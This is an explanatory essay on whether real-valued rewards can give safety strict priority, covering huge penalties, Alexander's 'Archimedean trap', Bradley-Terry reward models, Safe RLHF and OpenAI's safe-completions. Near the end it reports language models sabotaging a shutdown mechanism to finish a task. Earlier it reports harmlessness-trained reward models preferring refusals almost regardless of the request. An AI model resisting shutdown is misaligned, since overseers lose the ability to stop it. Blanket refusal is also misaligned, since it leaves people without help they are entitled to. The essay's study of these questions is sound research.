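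The rounding error depends on the size of the total being stored. At a 2 per cent risk of disaster, a penalty of 100 million gives an expected penalty of 2 million, and the numbers the program can store near that size are only 1/8 apart. The error is largest when disaster is likely, or when the program stores the full penalty after a disaster.

A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, which is more than enough for this example but can be too few for several levels of priority. If ten objectives each take whole-number values from 0 to 999, the weights are 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on up to 10²⁷. The 64-bit format represents every whole number only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, which is enough for five of these objectives. *Working With Multiple Objectives*, part of the manual for the commercial optimisation program Gurobi, advises users to avoid very large weights. Gurobi also offers a hierarchical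 method that handles objectives in order of priority.

Rare disasters cause a further problem for learning. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million and a penalty of 100 million, the expected penalty is 100. But almost every run has no penalty and a rare one has the full penalty, so the standard deviation is about 100,000. An agent would need about 10 billion runs to estimate the expected penalty with a standard error of 1. Estimating safety and reward separately keeps this noise out of the estimate of reward, though it doesn't make the disaster any easier to observe.

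In a small grid world with a lava square, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents with larger penalties took longer to learn. Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the calculation numerically unstable. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. But moderate penalties can work well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods met the safety constraints and outperformed some algorithms designed for constrained problems.

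### Alexander's "Archimedean trap"

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that restricting rewards to real numbers limits more than safety. The conclusion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as general as a human's.

1. An AGI should be able to understand and attempt tasks whose rewards are non-Archimedean.
2. Real numbers cannot accurately measure non-Archimedean rewards.
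3. Traditional reinforcement learning uses only real-valued rewards, so it misleads agents about these tasks.
4. Therefore, traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI.

To support the second premise, Alexander generalises the Archimedean property so that it applies to options that cannot be added. For a fixed positive real number r, x is significantly less than y if x ≤ y − r. If each number in an infinite sequence is significantly less than the next, the sequence eventually exceeds any given real number, because n steps add at least nr.

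For other kinds of options, Alexander starts with a relation "significantly less than". He calls it Archimedean if, whenever each option in an infinite sequence is significantly less than the next, the sequence eventually becomes significantly greater than any given option. A real-valued function f measures the options accurately if, for some fixed r > 0, x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r. No such function exists for a non-Archimedean relation. Suppose f did exist, and take such a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … that never becomes significantly greater than some option y. Since f rises by at least r at each step, f(xₙ) is at least f(x₀) + nr. For large enough n it therefore exceeds f(y) by at least r, which makes xₙ significantly greater than y, a contradiction.

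One of Alexander's examples is a robotic surgeon that can choose from an endless series of bad procedures. Each is significantly worse than the one before, but all are significantly better than killing the patient. Other examples involve the beauty of songs and the strength of mathematical theories.

Alexander anticipates the reply that a large finite reward can stand in for an infinite one, and answers with an example involving two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses whose number is a power of 2 (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing on the others. Suppose we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000. After 2²⁰ (1,048,576) presses of the blue button, the next reward takes another 1,048,576 presses. The same number of red presses would give 1,048,576, which is more than 1,000,000, so the agent switches to red, although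 the infinite reward would still justify continuing to press blue.

The example is correct and agrees with the earlier bound. The rewards forgone while waiting correspond to H, and they grow without limit. The result for finite processes does not apply, because the environment must count the presses and so has infinitely many states. We could let the blue payments grow with the waiting time, but Alexander objects that this builds the correct behaviour into the reward, which we can do only because we completely understand such a simple environment.

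### The demand for a minimum gap

The impossibility result depends on r being fixed. If the real numbers only have to preserve the ranking, we can give the surgeon's procedures the values −1/2, −2/3, −3/4 and so on, and give killing the patient the value −1. Each procedure is then worse than the one before, and killing the patient is worst. Alexander acknowledges that such measures exist but describes them as having diminishing returns. The differences between successive procedures shrink towards zero, so even tiny measurement errors eventually exceed them.

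This is a reasonable practical concern, but it does not show that real numbers cannot represent the rewards. Survival chances of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep improving, and certain survival is better than all of them. If someone regards each improvement as significant, the chances are non-Archimedean by Alexander's definition, even though they are real numbers. The ranking of songs or theories does not rule out real values either. An agent can type only finite strings of symbols, and there are countably many of these, so any preference order over them has a real-valued utility.

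Alexander's case is stronger when results are uncertain, because the agent then averages rewards. Suppose a harmless operation has the value 0. With the values above, the surgeon would choose an operation with a 60 per cent chance of being harmless and a 40 per cent chance of killing the patient over the mildest bad procedure, since its average value of −0.4 is greater than −0.5. Someone who would never accept any risk of killing the patient to avoid such a procedure violates continuity and so has no real-valued linear utility. This is true even if there is only one bad procedure, and the argument doesn't require an infinite sequence or a minimum gap.

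### From rewards to general intelligence

The step from rewards to AGI is much weaker. An agent meets only finitely many options in any finite time, and real numbers can represent any ranking of finitely many options, with a gap of 1 between levels. A computer with finite memory also cannot store infinitely many values, whatever number system they come from. Restricting rewards to real numbers might still mislead an agent in the long run, as with the buttons, but does not prevent it from attempting the task.

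A real-valued reward can also train an agent on a task whose goal is lexicographic. Suppose we repeatedly show an agent two of the hospital's programmes and give it a reward of 1 if it picks the one the hospital prefers and 0 otherwise. The agent can learn to compare deaths first and improved patients second. Alexander might again object that we are building in the right answers, but we can judge which of two results is better without knowing how to achieve either.

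People can attempt all of Alexander's tasks too. If the argument showed that learning from real-valued rewards cannot produce this ability, it would also imply that people do not learn only from such rewards. That may be true, but Alexander gives no evidence for it.

Alexander responds to the complaint that the mathematical examples are contrived by saying that proofs about computers often rely on contrived programs. This is a good defence of the impossibility result, since a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. It is a weaker defence of the conclusion about AGI, which concerns what a training method will probably produce. To support that conclusion, we would need evidence that such tasks matter to developing general abilities.

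### Alexander's remedies and later work

Alexander's first remedy is preference-based reinforcement learning, where the agent receives comparisons between actions or sequences of actions instead of numerical rewards. However, many of the learning algorithms turn these comparisons into real-valued scores, and so do not avoid the restriction.

The second remedy is to take rewards from a larger number system. Alexander considers Laurent series the most practical choice for simple problems, such as a cancer treatment in which the patient's death should count as infinitely bad. But Laurent series cannot represent an endless sequence of ever higher infinite levels that all lie below one further value, which Alexander argues is needed to represent the strength of mathematical theories. The hyperreals can represent such a sequence but have no explicit construction. The surreal numbers therefore seem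 most promising to Alexander, who still hesitates to call them practical.

Fractional exponents give more choices. The values ε^(−1/2), ε^(−2/3), ε^(−3/4) and so on are each infinitely greater than the one before, and all are infinitely smaller than ε⁻¹. The Hahn field with fractional exponents, which is explicitly defined, contains all of them.

Alexander's version of "significantly less than" for Laurent series compares only their leading terms, so 1 and 1 + 5ε do not differ significantly. For a hospital with the utility m + εn, two programmes that prevent the same number of deaths would then not differ significantly even if one improved the condition of five more patients. The usual order on Laurent series does not have this problem.

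The dispute over scalar rewards has continued since Alexander's paper. Shakerinava and colleagues cite David Silver and colleagues (2021) for the standard view that a scalar reward is enough to specify goals, and Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022) for the reply that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. Shakerinava and colleagues' own two-component utility requires a much simpler structure than the surreal numbers.

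## What reward models learned from comparisons can represent

In the examples so far, someone wrote down the agent's rewards in advance. Developers of language models usually learn the rewards from people's choices instead. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a real-valued score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the people choosing always put safety before helpfulness, the scores can reproduce their ranking of responses, but they can't represent the rule that no gain in helpfulness makes up for any loss of safety.

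### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equivalently, r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A to B, called the log-odds. If people prefer A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is about 1.1. If they prefer A 99 times out of 100, the gap is about 4.6.

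Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A comparison in which the chosen response scores g more than the rejected one adds log(1 + e^(−g)) to the total error, and this term always shrinks as g increases. The error depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and the scores have no natural zero.

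In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so log-odds add along chains of comparisons. If people prefer A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1. Hölder's method derives real-valued differences from axioms about how intervals join, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes them from the start. This assumption is strong because ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model has to produce all 45 probabilities from nine independent gaps.

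Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are h(A)/h(B). Otherwise, fitting gives the closest probabilities the model can represent, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75 per cent of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the fitted probabilities are about 68 per cent for A over B and for B over C, and 82 per cent for A over C. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts 90 per cent for A over C. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collected as well as on what people prefer.

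### Ranking responses and ranking policies

There are only countably many possible responses, so any complete and transitive ranking of them has a real-valued ordinal utility, even if it puts safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. A utility for that safety-first ranking could give safe responses scores between 1 and 2 and harmful ones scores between 0 and 1, with more helpful responses higher in each range.

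The problem arises when training averages the scores. For any prompt, a language model is a lottery over responses, and training raises its expected score. Suppose a dull safe answer scores 1.1, an excellent safe answer 1.9 and a harmful answer 0.5. A model that always gives the dull answer has an expected score of 1.1. A model that gives the excellent answer 99 per cent of the time and the harmful answer otherwise has an expected score of 1.886, although someone who gives safety unlimited priority would prefer the model that always gives the dull answer. Widening the gap between the scores of safe and harmful answers would lower the acceptable risk of harm, but any finite gap would leave some risk acceptable. Adding scores over a conversation causes the same problem, since a harmful answer followed by an excellent one scores 2.4, while two dull answers score 2.2.

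Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that if developers maximised the expected score alone, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Only the ranking of responses would then matter. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from the version they started with. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of a harmful response against a safe one therefore fall by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the safe response's score minus the harmful one's, and no finite gap reduces them to zero. If the original odds are 1 to 10, the gap is 8 and β is 1, the new odds are about 1 to 30,000.

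### Responses that never lose

Suppose the data contain many comparisons between safe and harmful responses, and the safe response wins every time. Whatever the current scores are, adding 1 to the score of every safe response improves the fit to these comparisons and doesn't change the fit to comparisons within each group. No finite scores therefore fit best. With a gap of 5 between a safe and a harmful response, the model predicts that the harmful one will win 0.7 per cent of the time. With a gap of 10 it predicts 0.005 per cent, which is closer to the observed zero.

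In general, a unique finite best fit exists if and only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, some member of the first group has beaten some member of the second. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits this result to both Zermelo and Lester Ford. When the condition fails, as Butler and Whelan describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, some probabilities in the best fit reach 0 or 1, which no finite gap between scores can produce.

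These statistical results suggest a connection with lexicographic utility. As the gap between the groups grows, the differences within each group stay finite if each group meets the condition on its own. In the limit, each response has a pair of values, the first for whether it is safe and the second for its score within its group. The data therefore suggest a lexicographic utility that real-valued scores can only approach.

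A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues needs a qualification for the same reason. They state that comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model whenever the winner and loser come from two independent sources, as when developers generate good responses with one system and bad responses with another. The score of a response is then the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under the good source divided by its probability under the bad one. If only the bad source can produce harmful responses, the ratio for each harmful response is zero and its score is minus infinity. The theorem therefore holds only if each source can produce every response in the comparisons.

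Some safety methods deliberately create data of this kind. They build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised its probability. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) tests a "safe-first" version, which prefers the more helpful response if both are harmless and the harmless one if only one is. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, reverses any comparison in which a harmful response beat a safe one. Harmful responses then never beat safe ones, so the data violate the condition for a finite fit. SafeDPO also adds an extra margin to these comparisons, but it is finite, and *BSO* calls it a heuristic.

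### How regularisation sets the gap

Developers can keep the fit finite by regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores or gaps. Suppose the only data are unanimous comparisons between one safe and one harmful response, and the penalty is proportional to the square of the gap g. Minimising the sum of the error and the penalty gives the following gaps.

| Unanimous comparisons | Gap with penalty g²/2 | Gap with penalty 5g² |
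|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.4 | 9.3 |

The gap depends on the number of comparisons and the strength of the penalty, but not on how much more important safety is than anything else, because the data contain no information about that.

Other methods limit the gap differently. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO overfits when preferences are deterministic, and that Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) avoids this by penalising the squared distance between the margin and 1. *Suan* (2026) likewise describes IPO as a way to stop the margin growing without bound. For a single pair in which a proportion p of people prefer the first response, the best margin under IPO is 2p − 1. A unanimous preference therefore gets a margin of 1, exactly twice the 0.5 that a 75 per cent preference gets. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*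 (2026) adds a different penalty to a Bradley-Terry reward model and proves that this also gives a finite optimum. These are sensible ways to prevent overfitting, but they make the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness a by-product of the training method.

### What a finite record can establish

A large set of unanimous comparisons does provide evidence of a large gap. Suppose people choose the harmful response with some small probability q, independently each time. The chance that they never choose it in 10,000 comparisons is (1 − q)^10,000, which is 5 per cent when q is about 0.0003. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 10,000 unanimous comparisons therefore rule out reversal rates above about 3 in 10,000. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that the gap is at least

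log(0.9997/0.0003) ≈ 8.1.

A million unanimous comparisons would raise this lower bound to about 12.7, and raising it to 20 would take about 1.5 billion. No finite number of comparisons could show that the gap is infinite, just as no finite number of measurements can refute the Archimedean axiom.

Even these bounds apply only to the kind of pair that people compared. If most pairs set a polite refusal against instructions for building a bomb, we can learn little from unanimous choices about whether people would accept slightly risky medical advice for the sake of clarity. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that a medical answer can win a comparison because it is clear and confident, even if it is less accurate or less safe. Such wins are reversals in the data, and they make the gap finite. But people may not have noticed the danger, so the reversals do not show that they would knowingly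 give up safety for clarity.

Simple mistakes have the same effect. Someone who gives safety unlimited priority but presses the wrong button 1 per cent of the time produces a gap of about 4.6, the same as someone who makes no mistakes but chooses the harmful response for its other merits 1 per cent of the time.

Forcing people to choose can also cause reversals. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who cannot compare two responses may choose differently on different occasions, and so appear irrational if a system assumes their preferences are complete. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lets people answer that two options are equally good or that they are incomparable. Its model reduces to Bradley-Terry if both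 answers have probability zero. These answers could reveal incomplete preferences, but not that a strict preference reflects unlimited priority.

### Certainty and strength of preference

A large gap between two scores shows that people agree on which answer is better, but not that the difference matters much. Suppose 99.9 per cent of people prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, and 99.9 per cent prefer the misspelled answer to a harmful one. Both gaps are about 6.9. Training that maximises the expected score would then favour correcting the spelling even at almost a 50 per cent risk of giving the harmful answer. People agree about the spelling because the difference is easy to see, though it matters less than avoiding harm.

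*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows if each comparison adds random noise to the difference in quality between two responses, and the noise always has a standard logistic distribution. The gap between the two responses' rewards then measures their difference in quality in units of noise. If some comparisons are noisier than others, for example because judging medical accuracy is noisier than judging spelling, equal gaps no longer represent equal differences in quality.

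Combining different people's choices blurs the distinction further. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses an earlier theorem that a reward model trained on unlimited data from a mixed crowd ranks options by Borda count, the average proportion of people who prefer an option to each of the alternatives. If everyone prefers a safe response to a harmful one, the safe response has the higher count. But if one person in ten rejects a response on absolute principle and the other nine mildly prefer it, it wins nine comparisons in ten, just as it would if the one person's objection were trivial. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of people in such a crowd, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

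To learn how people weigh safety against helpfulness, developers could ask them to compare lotteries instead of single responses. For example, they could ask whether a system that gives excellent answers but causes harm once in a million conversations is better than one that gives adequate answers and never causes harm. The answers would give direct evidence about continuity, although a finite number of them could only bound the acceptable risk.

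### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Some methods learn two sets of scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Safe RLHF, in which people judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. It then trains the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below zero.

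Chittepu and colleagues' own method, HC-RLHF, adds a statistical test. It first trains a language model under a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then measures the cost of the model's responses to prompts held back from training, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is above zero, it returns no model. The paper proves that the chance of returning an unsafe model stays below a level the user sets. It also reports that, in tests on three language models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness compared with earlier methods.

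"Unsafe" here means that the cost model's average score is too high. If 95 per cent of a language model's responses score −1 and 5 per cent score 10, the average is −0.45, which is within the limit. Very safe responses can therefore compensate for harmful ones.

Another problem is that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Safe RLHF gives zero a meaning by adding terms to the cost model's training that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so adding 1 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could change which language models pass the test.

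Other methods combine the two scores into one. *BSO* describes a method that subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The result is a scalar reward for any fixed λ, and whether λ is large enough depends on the smallest difference in risk the system will encounter.

### OpenAI's product of two scores

OpenAI's "safe-completions" method also combines a safety score with a helpfulness score. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI developed it because training models to either comply or refuse worked badly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is h × s. A full refusal can still score well on helpfulness if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives.

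A severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. But for less severe violations, the formula allows greater helpfulness to make up for lower safety. For example, a response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, while a perfectly safe response with helpfulness 0.4 gets only 0.40.

The formula does not give unlimited priority to avoiding severe violations either, because a severe violation earns zero, which is only the bottom of a finite scale. Suppose one policy always gives a perfectly safe response with helpfulness 0.5, and another gives a perfectly safe response with helpfulness 0.9 except when it commits a severe violation. The second has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a violation is below 44 per cent. A safe response with no helpfulness also earns zero.

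These examples show what the formula permits but not how often trained models take advantage of it. If a perfectly safe response with helpfulness 0.8 is available, no response with a safety score of 0.5 can earn more. Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training by generating four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with the earlier o3. They report that the method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, made the remaining violations less severe and substantially increased helpfulness.

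*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) uses a scalar reward that, unlike OpenAI's product, ranks every safe final answer above every unsafe one. An unsafe answer gets zero, or slightly more if the model activated its explicit safety reasoning. This puts safety first when ranking individual answers, but the rewards are finite, so the average reward can still favour accepting a small risk of an unsafe answer.

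### Learning a lexicographic order or a cycle

A model can also learn several rewards and their order of priority directly from comparisons. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed such a method, called LORI, for medical decisions in which doctors weigh several aims. For each reward, LORI calculates the probabilities that the first option is significantly better, significantly worse or not significantly different. The probability that it is significantly better is

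1 / (1 + e^(−α(d − ε))),

where d is the difference in that reward, α measures how consistent the choices are and ε is the smallest difference that counts as significant. Each later reward matters only if none of the earlier ones shows a significant difference. With a single reward and ε = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap multiplied by α.

Suppose α is 10 and ε is 0.5 for the first reward, and option A scores 1 higher than option B on that reward. The probability that A is significantly better is about 0.993, so A is chosen at least that often, however much worse it is on the second reward. In a weighted sum of the two rewards, a large enough difference in the second would reverse the choice. LORI can therefore represent the first reward's unlimited priority over the second, even when choices are noisy.

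The thresholds can produce cycles, as tolerances do in lexicographic learning algorithms. To recover an exact lexicographic order, ε must approach zero while α grows fast enough that αε tends to infinity. Otherwise noise would sometimes make exact ties look like significant differences. As with the hospital's choices, a weighted sum could fit any finite set of error-free data equally well.

Preference embeddings address a different limitation of the Bradley-Terry model, which is that it cannot represent cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any scalar score gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector instead of a number. A fixed formula turns two vectors into a score for the first response against the second, and swapping the responses changes the score's sign.

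*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which every vector has length 1. In two dimensions the vectors are points on a circle, and the score is the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of about 0.87. This cycle needs only two dimensions, although *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) associates cycles with more than two. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that such models predict cyclic preferences better than Bradley-Terry models do when both start from the same small language model.

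The General Preference Model adds the contributions of its vectors' components together. Lexicographic utilities have similar notation but are compared one component at a time. The model can represent cycles, but it cannot represent an infinite gap because each contribution is bounded when the vectors have length 1.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness in 2026

Studies from 2026 show that training a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness often works poorly. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on a widely used set of comparisons with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They used six small language models, three sizes from each of two families, and trained each one three times on the helpfulness part, three times on the harmlessness part and three times on both.

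Models trained only on harmlessness learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the request. On one set of test prompts, they judged correctly 98.7 per cent of the time when refusing was right, but only 5.8 per cent of the time when answering was right. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often performed worse than models specialised in one. On comparisons that at least one specialised model judged correctly, the mixed models were right an average of 57 per cent of the time for helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent for harmlessness tasks. Guessing between two responses would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the mixed models lacked much of what the specialised models had learned.

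Even when a mixed model judged correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. Tanwar and Atanasova trace the conflict to individual neurons. Nearly half of the neurons most associated with one aim were also associated with the other. Replacing the activity of these shared neurons in a mixed model with activity from a helpful model moved its scores in one direction, while using activity from a harmless model moved them in the other.

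This is not evidence that the preferences have no real-valued utility. The two parts of the data apply different standards, and the data don't specify how to combine them. The models were also small, and some used the GPT-2 architecture from 2019, so larger models may separate the two aims better.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict in language models trained with DPO. The helpfulness figures are the percentage of comparisons won, and the starting model is set at 50.

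| Training | Harmless responses (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety data only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness data only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Both at once, choosing from 16 responses per prompt | 99.5 | 54.4 |

Training on both kinds of data at once improved both measures, so the trade-off in the middle rows can be avoided. Huang and colleagues argue that the prompts are part of the problem, because a purely harmful request leaves little room for a helpful answer. Their method, MORA, rewrites prompts to combine several aims, and they report that it raises the average overall reward by 4.6 per cent when training for several aims at once.

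They describe the overall reward as a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. But in the experiments in the table's last row, whenever there was an unsafe response, they chose the highest-scoring safe response as the winner and the lowest-scoring unsafe one as the loser. The labels therefore gave safety strict priority, unlike the weighted sum. Both measures improved, but average rates cannot distinguish strict priority from a large weight, so the improvement does not show which of these the trained model follows.

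### Strict rules and weighted training

OpenAI's account of safe-completions contains a similar mismatch between the stated aim and the reward used in training. Yuan and colleagues state the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the limits of the safety policy, so helpfulness counts only within those limits. The policy on illicit behaviour forbids responses that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action but allows general information, which the model should also refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm. The evaluation treats the limits as strict, since graders label each response safe or unsafe and the reported helpfulness covers only the safe ones. The training reward, however, falls gradually as violations become more severe, and so weighs safety against helpfulness.

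This mismatch may be deliberate. A gradual penalty gives a model more information about how to improve than a score that treats every violation alike. But the mismatch means that a strict rule in a published policy is not evidence that the reward gives safety strict priority.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that some rules should have strict priority in the utility itself. They consider a system that should shut down when told to but otherwise do its task well. If its utility is the sum of a value for the task and a fixed value for shutting down, it will try either to avoid shutdown or to bring it about. They make the value of shutting down depend on whether the system was told to, and use a lexicographic utility that ranks obeying the instruction above doing the task. They suggest that a developer's instructions could have the same priority over users' instructions.

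Developers already intend system prompts, which contain their standing instructions to a model, to take precedence over users' messages. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message. System prompts therefore did not have strict priority in these models, although the experiment does not show that real-valued rewards were the cause.

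As with penalties for disasters, a large enough finite value for obedience would work unless the value of the task is unbounded or the risks of disobedience can be arbitrarily small. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from comparisons. The unlimited priority is even harder to learn. No finite set of comparisons can establish it, so developers would have to build it in as a rule.
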